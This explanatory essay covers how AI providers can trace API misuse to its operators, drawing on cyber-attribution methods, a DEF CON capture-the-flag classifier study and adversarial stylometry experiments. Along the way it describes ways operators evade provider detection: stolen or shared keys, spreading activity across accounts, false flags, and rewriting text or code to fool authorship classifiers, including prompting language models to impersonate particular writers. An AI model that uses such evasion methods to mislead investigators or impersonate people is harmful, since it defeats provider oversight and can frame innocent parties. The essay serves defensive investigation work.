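# Tracing misuse of AI models served over an API when users disguise who they are: lessons from cyber-attribution

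## What attribution means when a model is reached through an API

Attribution means inferring who is responsible for an act from the evidence it leaves. In computer security the act is usually an intrusion into a network, and governments, security firms and academics have argued for decades about how to trace one to the people behind it. Providers, the companies that run large AI models, now face a version of the same task. They sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text over the internet to a model on the provider's servers and receive an answer. Most customers use the model for ordinary purposes, but some use it for fraud, malware or propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

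A provider that finds misuse wants to know who is responsible, but some users deliberately make the evidence misleading. Investigators of cyberattacks have dealt with planted clues, borrowed servers and fake hacker groups. How much their experience helps a provider depends on how similar the evidence is. The victim of an intrusion typically has malicious files and server logs but rarely sees the attackers' planning. A provider may have that planning in the users' prompts, but no evidence of what happened to the victim.

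### From a harmful text to a sponsor

Suppose a bank's customers receive an email, written by an AI model, asking them to confirm their passwords on a fake website. The email is the output. The model produced it in response to a request, which is one message to the provider containing a prompt. The request carried a credential, which is an API key or session token that lets its holder send requests charged to an account. The account holder is the person or company that signed up for that account. The operator is whoever directed the request, and may not be the account holder. The operator may be acting on behalf of a sponsor, meaning a state, company or gang.

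An intermediary, such as an application or a reseller, often passes the operator's request to the provider. This changes what the provider can see at almost every link in the chain.

| Link | What the provider usually sees if the operator connects directly | What it sees through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The full text, if the provider stores it | The same text, before any editing by the intermediary |
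| Request | Prompt, model, settings, time, network address | The prompt as the intermediary passed it on; the intermediary's address |
| Credential | The operator's key or token | The intermediary's key, which many customers may share |
| Account | Usage history and payment records | The intermediary's history and payments |
| Account holder | Sign-up details, sometimes a verified identity | The intermediary |
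| Operator | No direct view; clues in prompts, habits and hours | Clues in the prompts, plus any user label the intermediary supplies |
| Sponsor | No direct view; clues in the choice of targets | The same clues, mixed with other customers' traffic |

An email carries no request number, so to trace one back to the request that produced it, a provider has to search its stored outputs for a match. The search fails if the operator rewrote the text or the provider kept no copy. Some of OpenAI's customers have "zero data retention", which means the company does not keep their content. For these organisations, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company adds safeguards that act on single requests. Many investigations start with a request that an automated classifier has flagged, and the provider may never learn what became of the output.

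A credential is also weak evidence of who sent a request. It shows that the sender could spend an account's money, but employees share keys, thieves copy them and developers publish them by accident. Some products have stricter controls. OpenAI ties approval for its reviewed cybersecurity programme to a particular person or service, organisation and project. Customers of its GPT-6 Cyber model must also list the network addresses they will connect from, which should make a stolen key of little use elsewhere.

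Applications can hide their users from the model provider but still help it tell them apart. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that developers send a stable "safety identifier" for each user. The application first hashes the user's email address or internal ID, using a function that always turns the same input into the same string and makes the input hard to recover. OpenAI can then recognise a returning user without learning their name. Gateways can relay such identifiers. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* gives developers the code for attaching one, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, incorporates the identifier into its own hashed one and never forwards the original.

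The reliability of a label of this kind depends on the party that issues it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* permits a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, so the same person can return the next day under a new label. Someone with two logins has two labels, and a dishonest intermediary can invent as many as it likes. If an application sends no labels, the provider can trace misuse only to the organisation, and OpenAI warns that it may then suspend the whole organisation's access.

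### How investigators attribute cyberattacks

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the technical level, analysts establish how an intrusion worked. At the operational level, they piece together the attack as a whole, including its architecture and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, they judge who is responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow from the technical level to the strategic, because forensic traces can settle how an intruder got in, but identifying a motive requires hypotheses and judgement. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* sorts attributions by whether they identify a machine, the person operating it, or the party ultimately responsible. For an API, these correspond roughly to the credential, the operator and the sponsor.

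Analysts can be more certain about who sponsored an attack than about which group carried it out. In January 2022 attackers hit Ukrainian government bodies with destructive software in an operation known as WhisperGate. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) recounts how security firms disagreed about the group behind it. ESET attributed it, with varying confidence, to Sandworm, a unit of the Russian military intelligence service (GRU), while Microsoft tracked a separate group, which it later named Cadet Blizzard. All of them agreed that the GRU was responsible. In September 2024 a US court unsealed an indictment of five members of a different GRU unit, number 29155. Analysts thus agreed on the sponsor well before they agreed on the operator, although an indictment is a charge rather than ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who did it.

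The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. The guide sorts indicators into tradecraft (habits of working), infrastructure, malware, intent, and information from outside sources. It ranks tradecraft first because people change habits less easily than tools. Most of these indicators have a counterpart in API traffic. Prompting style is tradecraft, network addresses and payment cards are infrastructure, and users sometimes state their intent in prompts. Malware has the weakest counterpart because an operator installs nothing on the provider's machines, although the script that sends the requests may have recognisable quirks.

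Clues of the same kind can differ greatly in value. Rid and Buchanan report that researchers were reasonably certain the same people wrote Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying tool Duqu, because the two shared key modules that few others could have obtained. Shared code that criminals commonly use would have been very weak evidence. Investigators constantly rely on working hours and language settings, even though both are easy to fake. The US indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 noted that activity on their control servers dropped off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching business hours in Shanghai.

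Linking an operator to a sponsor usually takes evidence from outside the incident. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike connected the handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping through registration data, found his online photo album, and matched buildings in the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they note that other leading firms are more sceptical of research on online personas. They call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its "aperture", and count it among the strongest reasons why states with capable intelligence agencies do better than private firms. American investigators who traced the Moonlight Maze intrusions of the late 1990s to the Russian government checked old overhead imagery for newly installed communications equipment on suspected buildings.

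An AI provider sees its own traffic in great detail but little beyond it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and open sources among the ways the company finds misuse, and promises attribution only "where the evidence allows". The company's next step is to ban the accounts, which it can do without knowing who sponsored the misuse.

After gathering clues, analysts have to weigh them. The National Academies describe the analysis of competing hypotheses as perhaps the best known structured technique in intelligence work. Heuer (1999) set it out for the CIA's analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to counter the common habit of picking the most likely explanation and then collecting support for it. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst first lists all reasonable hypotheses, then the evidence, and enters both in a matrix. The analyst works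 across each row, asking how well one item of evidence fits each hypothesis, and removes items that fit them all equally. The analyst then works down the columns, trying to refute each hypothesis rather than confirm it. Finally, the analyst tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items, reports the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future observations that would change the assessment.

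A hypothetical case shows how the method applies to API evidence. A provider finds phishing emails among the model outputs sent to a small software firm's account. The firm runs a chatbot whose server adds the same instructions to every prompt.

| Evidence | The firm's staff did it | A thief has the key | A user of the chatbot did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requests carry the firm's key | Fits | Fits | Fits |
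| They come from a network the firm has never used | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| They lack the chatbot's fixed instructions | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |
| The key appeared in public code a day earlier | Coincidence | Fits | Coincidence |

The top row doesn't help in choosing between the hypotheses, although it looks like the most damning evidence against the firm. In Heuer's terms, it lacks diagnosticity. He compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The missing instructions nearly rule out the chatbot user, and theft has the least evidence against it. But a dishonest employee could have published the key on purpose and connected from elsewhere. Heuer's chapter uses deception as the standard example of a hypothesis that is unproven but not disproved. Good deception leaves little evidence, so the analyst should keep the possibility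 open at least until a systematic search has found nothing. He also suggests rating how easily someone could fake each item of evidence, and the leaked key would be easy to fake.

### Four kinds of disguise

Accounts of cyber-attribution often group different kinds of concealment together. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*, for instance, mentions impersonating other computers, using virtual private networks and hijacking devices in a single sentence. For tracing API misuse, it helps to separate four things.

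Hiding removes or blurs a trace. A common example is a virtual private network, which relays traffic so that the recipient sees the network's address instead of the user's. Many honest people use one. Spreading divides one operator's activity among many accounts so that each looks small. Borrowed access is the use of another party's real infrastructure or credentials, which makes that party look responsible even if the operator doesn't care who gets blamed. According to Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, attackers quite often launch intrusions from an earlier victim's machine. A false flag is evidence arranged to make an act look like the work of a particular other party. The WhisperGate attackers attempted one when they defaced Ukrainian government websites with messages meant to look like the work of Polish hackers.

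Unlike other disguises, a false flag must be intended to put the blame on someone else. An attacker may use a stolen API key to get free computing, to hide, or to incriminate the key's owner, and the provider's logs can look the same in all three cases. Calling the use of a stolen key a false flag therefore requires evidence of purpose beyond the theft itself. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a borderline case. The group that claimed it, the Guardians of Peace, was apparently fictitious. If the FBI was right to blame North Korea, the name drew attention away from the sponsor without framing any real organisation.

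Porter doubts that forensic clues alone will expose a good deception. Classical theory, built on stage magic and warfare, holds that every deception creates incongruities that let an observer detect it. Porter objects that this assumes physical constraints. An army has to build its inflatable aircraft, whereas a digital decoy takes a few keystrokes to make. He wants analysts to ask instead how many people an operation needed, how they kept up the pace and who paid for it, since an organisation's size is harder to disguise than its tools. A provider can measure volume and pace well if it has grouped the right accounts together.

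### Naming a culprit and grouping accounts

Investigators use "attribution" for two tasks. One is choosing a culprit from a list of suspects. The other is deciding which incidents or accounts have the same operator, which an investigator can do without any idea who the operator is.

Adamov and Carlsson's work on WhisperGate illustrates what happens when classifiers must choose from a fixed list of suspects. They trained eight standard machine-learning classifiers on the indicators and techniques of ten groups, then gave them the WhisperGate evidence. Five ranked Sandworm first, and three ranked Ember Bear first, which is another name for the hackers of Unit 29155. None of the eight could name a group outside the ten. This limit does no harm when the list is known to contain the culprit (a closed set), but a provider seldom has such a list. When they asked ChatGPT for its five most probable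 culprits, it gave Sandworm 80 percent, three other groups between 60 and 70, and North Korea's Lazarus 55. These figures add up to 330 percent, so they cannot be the probabilities of rival explanations.

Grouping has no list to choose from, and even the number of operators is unknown. Take five accounts, A to E. One operator runs A, B and C, and another runs D and E. An investigator can divide five accounts into groups in 52 ways, and ten accounts in 115,975. Two kinds of error are possible:

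- A false merge treats accounts of different operators as belonging to one. Suppose that C and D happen to use the same office network and the investigator takes this as proof of a common operator. All five accounts now form one group. Of the ten possible pairs, six (each of A, B and C with each of D and E) are wrongly joined.
- A false split treats accounts of one operator as belonging to several. Suppose that the investigator overlooks what connects C to its partners, because its owner paid with a different card. The groups are now A and B, C alone, and D and E. Two pairs, A with C and B with C, are wrongly separated.

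A wrong link did more damage than a missing one because links chain together. Threat intelligence has the same problem, since every firm invents its own names for hacker groups. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025) describes a method that draws each firm's name as a point, joins two points whenever a source lists one name as an alias of the other, and treats each connected cluster as presumably one actor. A single mistaken alias can therefore merge two actors. Experts also disagree about which names refer to the same group. Adamov and Carlsson themselves list Saint Bear as another name for the Unit 29155 group in one passage, but elsewhere treat Saint Bear and Ember Bear as two separate users of the same malware.

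The two errors also harm different people. After a false merge, the investigator blames the second operator for the first one's conduct and applies any name found for A to E as well. A false split makes a large operation look like several small ones, each perhaps too small for a provider to act on, and hides the signs of organisational size that Porter relies on.

### Weighing evidence with odds

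Heuer's chapter lets analysts replace the matrix's verbal entries with numbers, by asking how probable each item of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a conclusion. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the suspicion before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds describe it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect was responsible than if someone else was.

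Suppose that a provider has banned an operator, X, and knows from experience that about one in every hundred newly flagged accounts is X coming back. The prior odds that a new flagged account is X's are 1 to 99. Its prompts follow an unusual template, which appears in 80 percent of X's accounts and 1 percent of other flagged accounts. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80, and the posterior odds are 80 to 99, or a probability of about 45 percent. The account is still slightly more likely to belong to someone else, because so few flagged accounts are X's to begin with. The account is also active in X's usual hours, as are 90 percent of X's accounts and 30 percent of the others. This second likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 240 to 99 and the probability to about 71 percent.

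Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the clues are independent once we know whether X is the operator. If the template circulates mainly on a forum in X's time zone, other people who use it will also tend to keep X's hours, and the second clue adds less than a factor of 3. Rid and Buchanan distrust formulas in this field because abstraction can hide a lack of insight. A provider will also rarely know its percentages as exactly as the example assumes. But even a rough estimate makes the analyst consider how often the clue would turn up if the suspect were not involved. The example also assumes no deception, so the 1 percent can come from a count of past accounts. That count would no longer be a safe guide if someone had copied X's template to be mistaken for X.

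## The DEF CON contest: classifiers tested against known attackers

Researchers can measure how much copying harms attribution only in cases where they already know the culprit. Real intrusions seldom provide such cases, but hacking contests do, because the organisers record what every team sends. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) used the recordings of one contest to test whether machine-learning classifiers could tell which team had sent an attack. The best classifier was right 37 percent of the time, and they reported that deception, by which they meant teams reusing each other's code, accounted for most of the mistakes. Reuse was so common that it would have accounted for most of the mistakes even if copied attacks were no harder to attribute than others.

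### How the game produced copies

Twenty teams played in the 2013 capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Each team defended a server that ran the same programs, called services, into which the organisers had built security flaws. A team that found a flaw could repair its own server. It could also steal secret strings, called tokens, from the other teams by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

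The contest rules made it easy to copy exploits and rewarded teams for doing so. *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013), published by the contest's organizer, LegitBS, let every team download recordings of network traffic after a ten-minute delay. A team could find a rival's exploit in a recording and use it against the other teams. Teams that robbed the same service in the same scoring period split the 19 points for it, so three successful teams got six each. A copier therefore earned points and reduced the originator's share. The rules did not reward a team for getting a rival blamed.

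Teams copied exploits in other years too. *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* (Yam, 2016) examined traffic from the 2014 final and found that several teams had captured and reused opponents' exploits. In *DEF CON CTF 2020 was held Friday, August 7th through Sunday 9th*, the organisers of the 2020 final, Order of the Overflow, described replaying captured traffic as a tradition. They changed the rules because success often depended on who had the better replay tools. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* reports that many finalists use special tools to obscure their traffic and make their exploits harder to copy.

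Nunes and colleagues call an attack deceptive when several teams use the same payload, meaning the data that carries the exploit, against the same target. They treat the first team to use a payload as its originator and count every other team's use as deceptive, whatever the reason for the match. A team's attack would therefore count as deceptive even if it and the first team had both taken the code from a public website. The researchers compared payloads by their hashes, so only exact matches count, and a team that changed one byte of a rival's exploit would not be labeled deceptive.

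*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) reads more into the study, treating the contest as one in which players expected deception and benefited from it. It quotes Nunes and colleagues as writing that "players frequently launched attacks even when attribution could not be assured", but that sentence does not appear in their 2015 paper. The contest data show who reused whose code, but contain no evidence that anyone wanted to be mistaken for a rival. To study deliberate impersonation, researchers would have to ask people to imitate a chosen person, as some authorship experiments have done.

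### What the classifiers had to work with

LegitBS (2013) released the recordings after the contest. Every server kept its secrets at the same file path, as *Toward Argumentation-Based Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and Simari) explains, so traffic containing that path was probably an attempt to steal them. The researchers searched the recordings for the path and found about 10 million attacks, which used roughly a million distinct payloads.

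Each team had its own block of network addresses, and the recordings include the sender's address, so the researchers could label every attack with the team that sent it. This assumes that no team attacked from a rival's compromised machine. The classifiers learned from two histograms of each payload rather than from the addresses. One histogram counted how often each byte value occurred, and the other counted how often each processor instruction occurred, such as twelve "compare" instructions and eight "subtract" instructions. Identical payloads have identical histograms, even when different teams send them.

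The researchers made a separate dataset for each of the 20 targets and sorted it by time. A classifier trained on the first 90 percent of the attacks on one target, then had to name the sender of each attack in the last 10 percent. It could choose among the 19 other teams. Nunes and colleagues compared four standard methods:

| Method | How it chooses a team | Average accuracy over the 20 targets |
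|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many decision trees vote | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression | Weighs the features to give each team a probability | 0.31 |
| Support vector machine | Draws the widest possible boundaries between teams | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | Follows a series of tests on the features | 0.26 |
| Random guess | Picks one of 19 teams | 0.053 |

The random forest did best on every target, but its accuracy ranged from 0.22 for attacks on the team APT8 to 0.50 for attacks on Samurai. All four methods easily beat random guessing, but that is a weak baseline because some teams attacked far more than others. Nunes's dissertation, *Reasoning about Cyber Threat Actors* (2018), identifies teams that each sent more than 20 percent of all attacks on a particular target. Always naming such a team, without looking at the payload, would have been correct more than 20 percent of the time if the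 team kept up its share. A fairer test would compare the classifiers with that strategy.

### Did copying cause the errors?

The researchers sorted the random forest's mistakes into three types: attacks by the originator attributed to a copier, attacks by one copier attributed to another, and attacks whose payload was absent from the training data. Copies made up most of the mistakes. The researchers present this as a main finding in the abstract and conclusion, but in their discussion of the errors they call it unsurprising, since copies made up almost 90 percent of all attacks.

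That remark undermines the finding. Take 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are copies, and suppose that the classifier gets 63 percent of everything wrong. It then makes 630 errors, and 567 of them, or 90 percent, fall on copies. In this case copying has no effect on difficulty at all, yet copies account for the "vast majority" of errors. The same total of 630 could also arise in other ways:

| Error rate on the 900 copies | Error rate on the other 100 attacks | Errors on copies | Errors on other attacks | Copies' share of errors |
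|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 567 | 63 | 90% |
| 67% | 27% | 603 | 27 | 96% |
| 60% | 90% | 540 | 90 | 86% |

In the last row, copies are much easier to attribute than other attacks but still account for most of the errors. The 2015 paper reports neither the error rate on copies nor the error rate on originals, so a reader can't tell these cases apart.

The closest figures are in Nunes's dissertation, but they describe a later system that combined the random forest with logical rules. The first version of that system had an accuracy of 0.67 for payloads that only one team had used in the training data (about 5 percent of the test attacks), 0.54 for payloads that several teams had used (about 80 percent), and 0.30 for new payloads (about 15 percent). That comes to roughly 17, 368 and 105 errors per 1,000 attacks. Payloads that several teams had used therefore produced about 75 percent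 of the errors, slightly less than their share of the attacks.

Even this comparison does not separate copies from originals. The middle group includes attacks by the originator, who often kept using an exploit after others had copied it. Copying also caused every error in the first group. When a payload had only one known user, the system always named that team, so it was wrong only when another team started using the payload during the test period.

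A better argument that copying does harm needs no error count. Suppose three teams send an identical payload to the same target 50, 30 and 20 times. The histograms are the same in all 100 cases, so a classifier that sees only the histograms must give the same answer each time and can be right at most 50 times. Without the copiers, it could have been right every time. How much accuracy the contest's classifiers lost this way depends on how evenly the teams shared each payload. The published averages do not show this, but Nunes and his co-authors released their processed dataset, so others could calculate it.

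### Removing copies from the training data

If copies confuse a classifier, removing some of them from its training data might help. Nunes and colleagues tried four ways of doing so with the random forest and left the test data unchanged. For each payload, they kept the attacks of only certain teams:

| Teams kept for each payload | Average accuracy | Targets (of 20) with better accuracy than before |
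|---|---|---|
| All teams (no removal) | 0.37 | – |
| The most frequent user | 0.40 | 11 |
| The three most frequent users | 0.42 | 11 |
| The originator | 0.34 | 8 |
| The most recent user | 0.36 | 8 |

Results for some teams differed greatly from the averages. Keeping the three most frequent users raised accuracy for attacks on the team Technopandas from 0.41 to 0.68. For attacks on Sutegoma2, all four methods reduced accuracy from 0.48 to 0.16 or 0.17. The researchers attribute such losses to changes during the game, since a team that dominated the training data did not always dominate the last tenth of the attacks.

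Keeping only the originator's attacks, which removes every copy, gave the worst result. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example the team that sent the payload 20 times invented it. The cleaned training data then links the payload to that team alone, so the classifier will always predict that team. If the teams keep using the payload in the same proportions, it will be right in only 20 cases out of 100, while predicting the most frequent user would be right in 50. The copies were evidence of who was currently using the payload, so Nunes and colleagues conclude that an analyst should not ignore them.

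In the dissertation, Nunes combined three of the methods, leaving out the one that kept only the most frequent user. The combined system named a team if at least two of the three methods predicted it, and otherwise used the prediction of the method that kept three users. This raised average accuracy to 0.46.

### Narrowing the suspects by argument

Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues (2016), in *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution*, tried to shorten the list of suspects before running the random forest. They used defeasible logic programming, which lets a computer reason with rules that have exceptions. Facts come from the recordings and are always true, strict rules always hold, and defeasible rules hold unless a contrary argument defeats them.

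Their example concerns an exploit that someone has used against the team Blue Lotus. In the earlier data, Robot Mafia used the exploit first, APT8 used it last and Pwnies used it most often. There is also a fact about timing. The system reasons as follows:

1. APT8 has used this exploit before, so a defeasible rule concludes that the new attack is a replay.
2. Robot Mafia used the exploit first, so another defeasible rule concludes that APT8 copied it.
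3. A copier of a replayed exploit is a possible culprit. This completes an argument that APT8 did it.
4. The timing fact supports an argument that APT8 did not do it. In the working system, this kind of rule compares the time since the payload's last use with the time that each team usually takes to copy. It rejects a team whose usual delay falls in a different range.
5. The system compares the two arguments about APT8 and prefers the more specific one. If it cannot rank them, they block each other and APT8 does not go on the list.
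6. A strict rule clears Robot Mafia, because the attack is a replay and APT8 was the last user. Another strict rule puts Pwnies on the list as the most frequent user.

The random forest then chooses from the remaining teams. An analyst can read the chain of rules to see why the system kept or dropped each team, but can't get that explanation from the forest's vote. The rules are cruder than they look, however. For example, the working system always clears the first team to use a shared payload, even if that team uses it again after others have copied it, and regardless of any other evidence.

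When a payload has never been used before, the system has no history for it, so it applies the rules to the three most similar payloads in the training data. A second version added the teams that had invented the most exploits, and a third added teams whose usual copying delay matched the timing of the attack. The 2016 paper reports accuracies of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.62 for these three versions, against 0.37 for the random forest alone. A fourth version, in Nunes's dissertation, prevented the timing rule from removing a team that frequently attacked the target, and reached 0.645.

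The dissertation also gives the average length of each list and how often it contained the true attacker. Dividing the accuracy by the second figure gives a rough estimate of how often the forest chose correctly when the right answer was available:

| System | Average number of suspects | True team on the list | Overall accuracy | Approximate accuracy when the true team is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
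| Random forest alone | 19 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| First set of rules | 6.07 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Rules for new payloads added | 5.03 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Teams with matching delays added | 7.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Frequent attackers of the target protected | 8.79 | 0.83 | 0.645 | 0.78 |

The first gain came from using the rules to remove about two-thirds of the suspects. The forest chose much better among the rest, even though the true team was missing from a third of the lists. In a workshop paper testing an early version, Nunes and colleagues similarly found that the forest was right more than 70 percent of the time when the true team was on the list. Most of the later gain came from widening the list again, so that the rules discarded the true team less often. The forest became hardly any better at choosing.

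Some of the improvement may be specific to this contest. The researchers examined the first system's mistakes on the test attacks, wrote new rules to address them, and tested those rules on the same attacks. Nunes's dissertation describes no separate data for developing the rules. Teams and scoring change from year to year, so a trial on another year's final would show how well the rules generalise.

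### What made the task easier than a real investigation

The true attacker was always one of 19 known teams, but real investigators seldom have a complete list of suspects. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) tested a way to keep a classifier from blaming a known hacker group for an unknown group's malware. They trained two yes-or-no classifiers for each known group and applied them in order of reliability. The system attributed each sample to the group whose classifier accepted it first, and named no group if none did. Compared with a conventional classifier on 12 known groups, this cut wrong attributions by 52 percent and correct ones by only 3 percent.

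In their hardest test, 87 percent of the samples came from 60 groups that the system had never seen. It abstained on 94 percent of these, and when it attributed a sample from a known group, it was right 95 percent of the time. But the mix of cases matters, as it did in the contest. Out of 1,000 such samples, 870 come from unknown groups, and the system wrongly attributes about 52 of them to known groups. Even if it correctly attributed all 130 samples from known groups, 52 of its 182 attributions, or 29 percent, would be wrong.

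The contest classifiers had no option to abstain. Nunes found that the random forest gave higher probabilities on average to its correct answers than to its mistakes, so requiring a minimum probability before naming anyone would probably have prevented some false accusations, but it would also have left more attacks unattributed.

The contest also supplied correct labels for training. Williams and colleagues had to rely on labels from expert analysts, as researchers who work with real malware usually do. When they combined two collections, 99 percent of the 514 samples in both had matching labels. This suggests there were few clerical errors, but two collections can agree because both repeat the same published attribution. If an attacker had deceived the original analysts, a classifier would learn their mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it.

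Finally, the same teams attacked the same targets repeatedly in a single game. About 85 percent of the test attacks used a payload the system had already seen, and the teams' habits had little time to change. Investigators of real intrusions often have much less evidence. Saha (2025), in *Advanced Persistent Threats*, analysed the behaviour and tools listed for hacker groups in two public databases and found that most groups had no distinctive behavioural signature.

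## Authorship experiments in which people imitate someone else

Stylometry uses writing style as a clue to authorship, often with classifiers trained on texts by known authors. The DEF CON teams copied exploits to score points, whereas participants in several stylometry experiments deliberately tried to fool the classifier. Because the researchers knew who had written every text, they could count how often a writer avoided recognition and how often the classifier named someone else.

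### Disguised prose and forged code

For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt collected at least 6,500 words of essays, reports and similar formal writing from each of 45 people. Each person then wrote a new passage describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In a second passage, they narrated their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of his novel *The Road*. The participants were not professional writers, and the whole task took about an hour.

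The researchers tested three classifiers on random groups of 5 to 40 authors. Accuracy on honest writing reached more than 95 percent. On the disguised passages it fell to about random guessing, which is 20 percent with 5 candidates and 2.5 percent with 40. The McCarthy imitations succeeded up to 67 percent of the time, but only about half as often against the classifier that was hardest to fool, which measured 557 features of each text.

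Both results probably exaggerate the participants' skill. The classifiers were trained on essays and reports, so they might have struggled with descriptions of a neighbourhood even if nobody had tried to hide their style. Brennan and colleagues had no control group that wrote about the new topic in its normal style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the study and concluded that the original had overstated the effect of disguise for this reason. In the imitation test, McCarthy's novel was the only fiction the classifiers were trained on, so any third-person story about someone's day may have looked more like his work than like a stranger's term paper.

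Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, ran a similar experiment with computer code, where habits such as how someone names variables can identify a programmer. They asked 28 programmers to edit one author's program so that it would pass as another's, and obtained 27 usable forgeries of five authors. They tested these on classifiers that chose among 5, 20 or 50 authors. The classifiers attributed the first attempts to the intended author 61 percent of the time. Participants could then see the classifiers' answers and keep editing, which raised the rate to 70 percent.

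Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, automated the deception. Their software rewrote programs by 204 people without changing what the programs did, and the accuracy of two leading classifiers fell from 90 and 88 percent to about 1 percent. In the imitation test, the researchers tried to make code by each of 20 programmers from this group pass as the work of each of the other 19. Fifteen students and professionals struggled to tell original code from rewritten code. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

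| Study | Candidates | Accuracy on honest work | Avoided recognition | Imitated the chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 5 to 40 writers | Over 95% at best | Roughly 80–97% | Up to 67% |
| Simko and colleagues | 5, 20 or 50 programmers | 82–100% | 80% | 70% |
| Quiring and colleagues | 204 programmers (20 for imitation) | 88–90% | 99% | 77–81% |

### Why framing someone is harder than hiding

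In all three studies, imitating a chosen person failed more often than avoiding recognition. Hiding succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, but framing someone requires one particular wrong answer. Suppose a disguise removes every useful clue, so a classifier choosing among 20 authors guesses at random. The writer escapes 95 percent of the time, but any given innocent person gets the blame only 5 percent of the time. With 200 authors, the figures are 99.5 and 0.5 percent. If the investigator can also answer "none of these", hiding becomes easier still, and framing becomes harder because the forgery must be convincing enough for the investigator to name someone.

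The two aims also require different knowledge. A writer can hide by dropping habits that are more common in their own work than in other people's, but framing someone also requires adopting habits that are common in the target's work and rare elsewhere, which gives a high likelihood ratio for the wrong person. The software of Quiring and colleagues imitated targets best when it had two samples of the target's code and could see the classifier's scores. Without the samples, its success rate fell to 71 percent against one classifier and 69 percent against the other. With samples but no access to the classifier, the rate was 52 percent, though the classifier in that test also had less training data. Someone trying to mislead a provider would usually be closer to the last case, since providers don't let outsiders query their attribution tools.

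The gap in the study by Simko and colleagues might be only ten points because all the participants were trying to forge. The 80 percent who avoided recognition therefore include everyone who succeeded at forgery and some who failed. People who only wanted to hide might have done better.

The same researchers showed the forgeries to 21 other programmers, who had first studied the target's real code. Each judged 12 programs, four of which were forgeries. The forgeries fooled them 57 percent of the time, but they judged 93 percent of the genuine programs correctly. They then judged the same 12 programs again after being warned that some might be forged. The forgeries now fooled them only 24 percent of the time, but their accuracy on genuine programs fell to 76 percent. Overall accuracy was about 76 percent both times, because there were twice as many genuine programs as forgeries. If forgeries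 made up less than a third of the cases, as they probably do in most investigations, the same warning would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

### Language models as imitators

Anyone can now ask a language model to write in another person's style. Two studies from 2026 found that simple requests like this mostly fail to fool authorship software.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. An imitation counted as a success if its measured style was close enough to the real reviews to suggest the same author. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2 never succeeded. Gemini did well largely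 by copying. With each of two prompts, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while the customers' own reviews repeated 58. An investigator who had the samples could find this copying with a text search. The researchers picked customers with unusually consistent styles, and the most consistent were generally the easiest to imitate.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. They scored the results with six methods that produce likelihood ratios, and most of the scores were evidence against the target being the author. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that this is partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary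 than human writers do, so these methods may have been detecting machine-written text rather than differences from the target's style. If so, they might also reject a genuine email that its author had polished with a model.

More elaborate attacks have done much better. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) used freely downloadable models to attack authorship verification systems. According to Gupta and Ishihara, the attacks' best success rates were 92 percent for hiding an author and 78 percent for impersonating one, a gap similar to those in the older studies. Newer models may also succeed where those in the two 2026 studies failed, since both studies tested models that have since been replaced.

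### Language models as investigators

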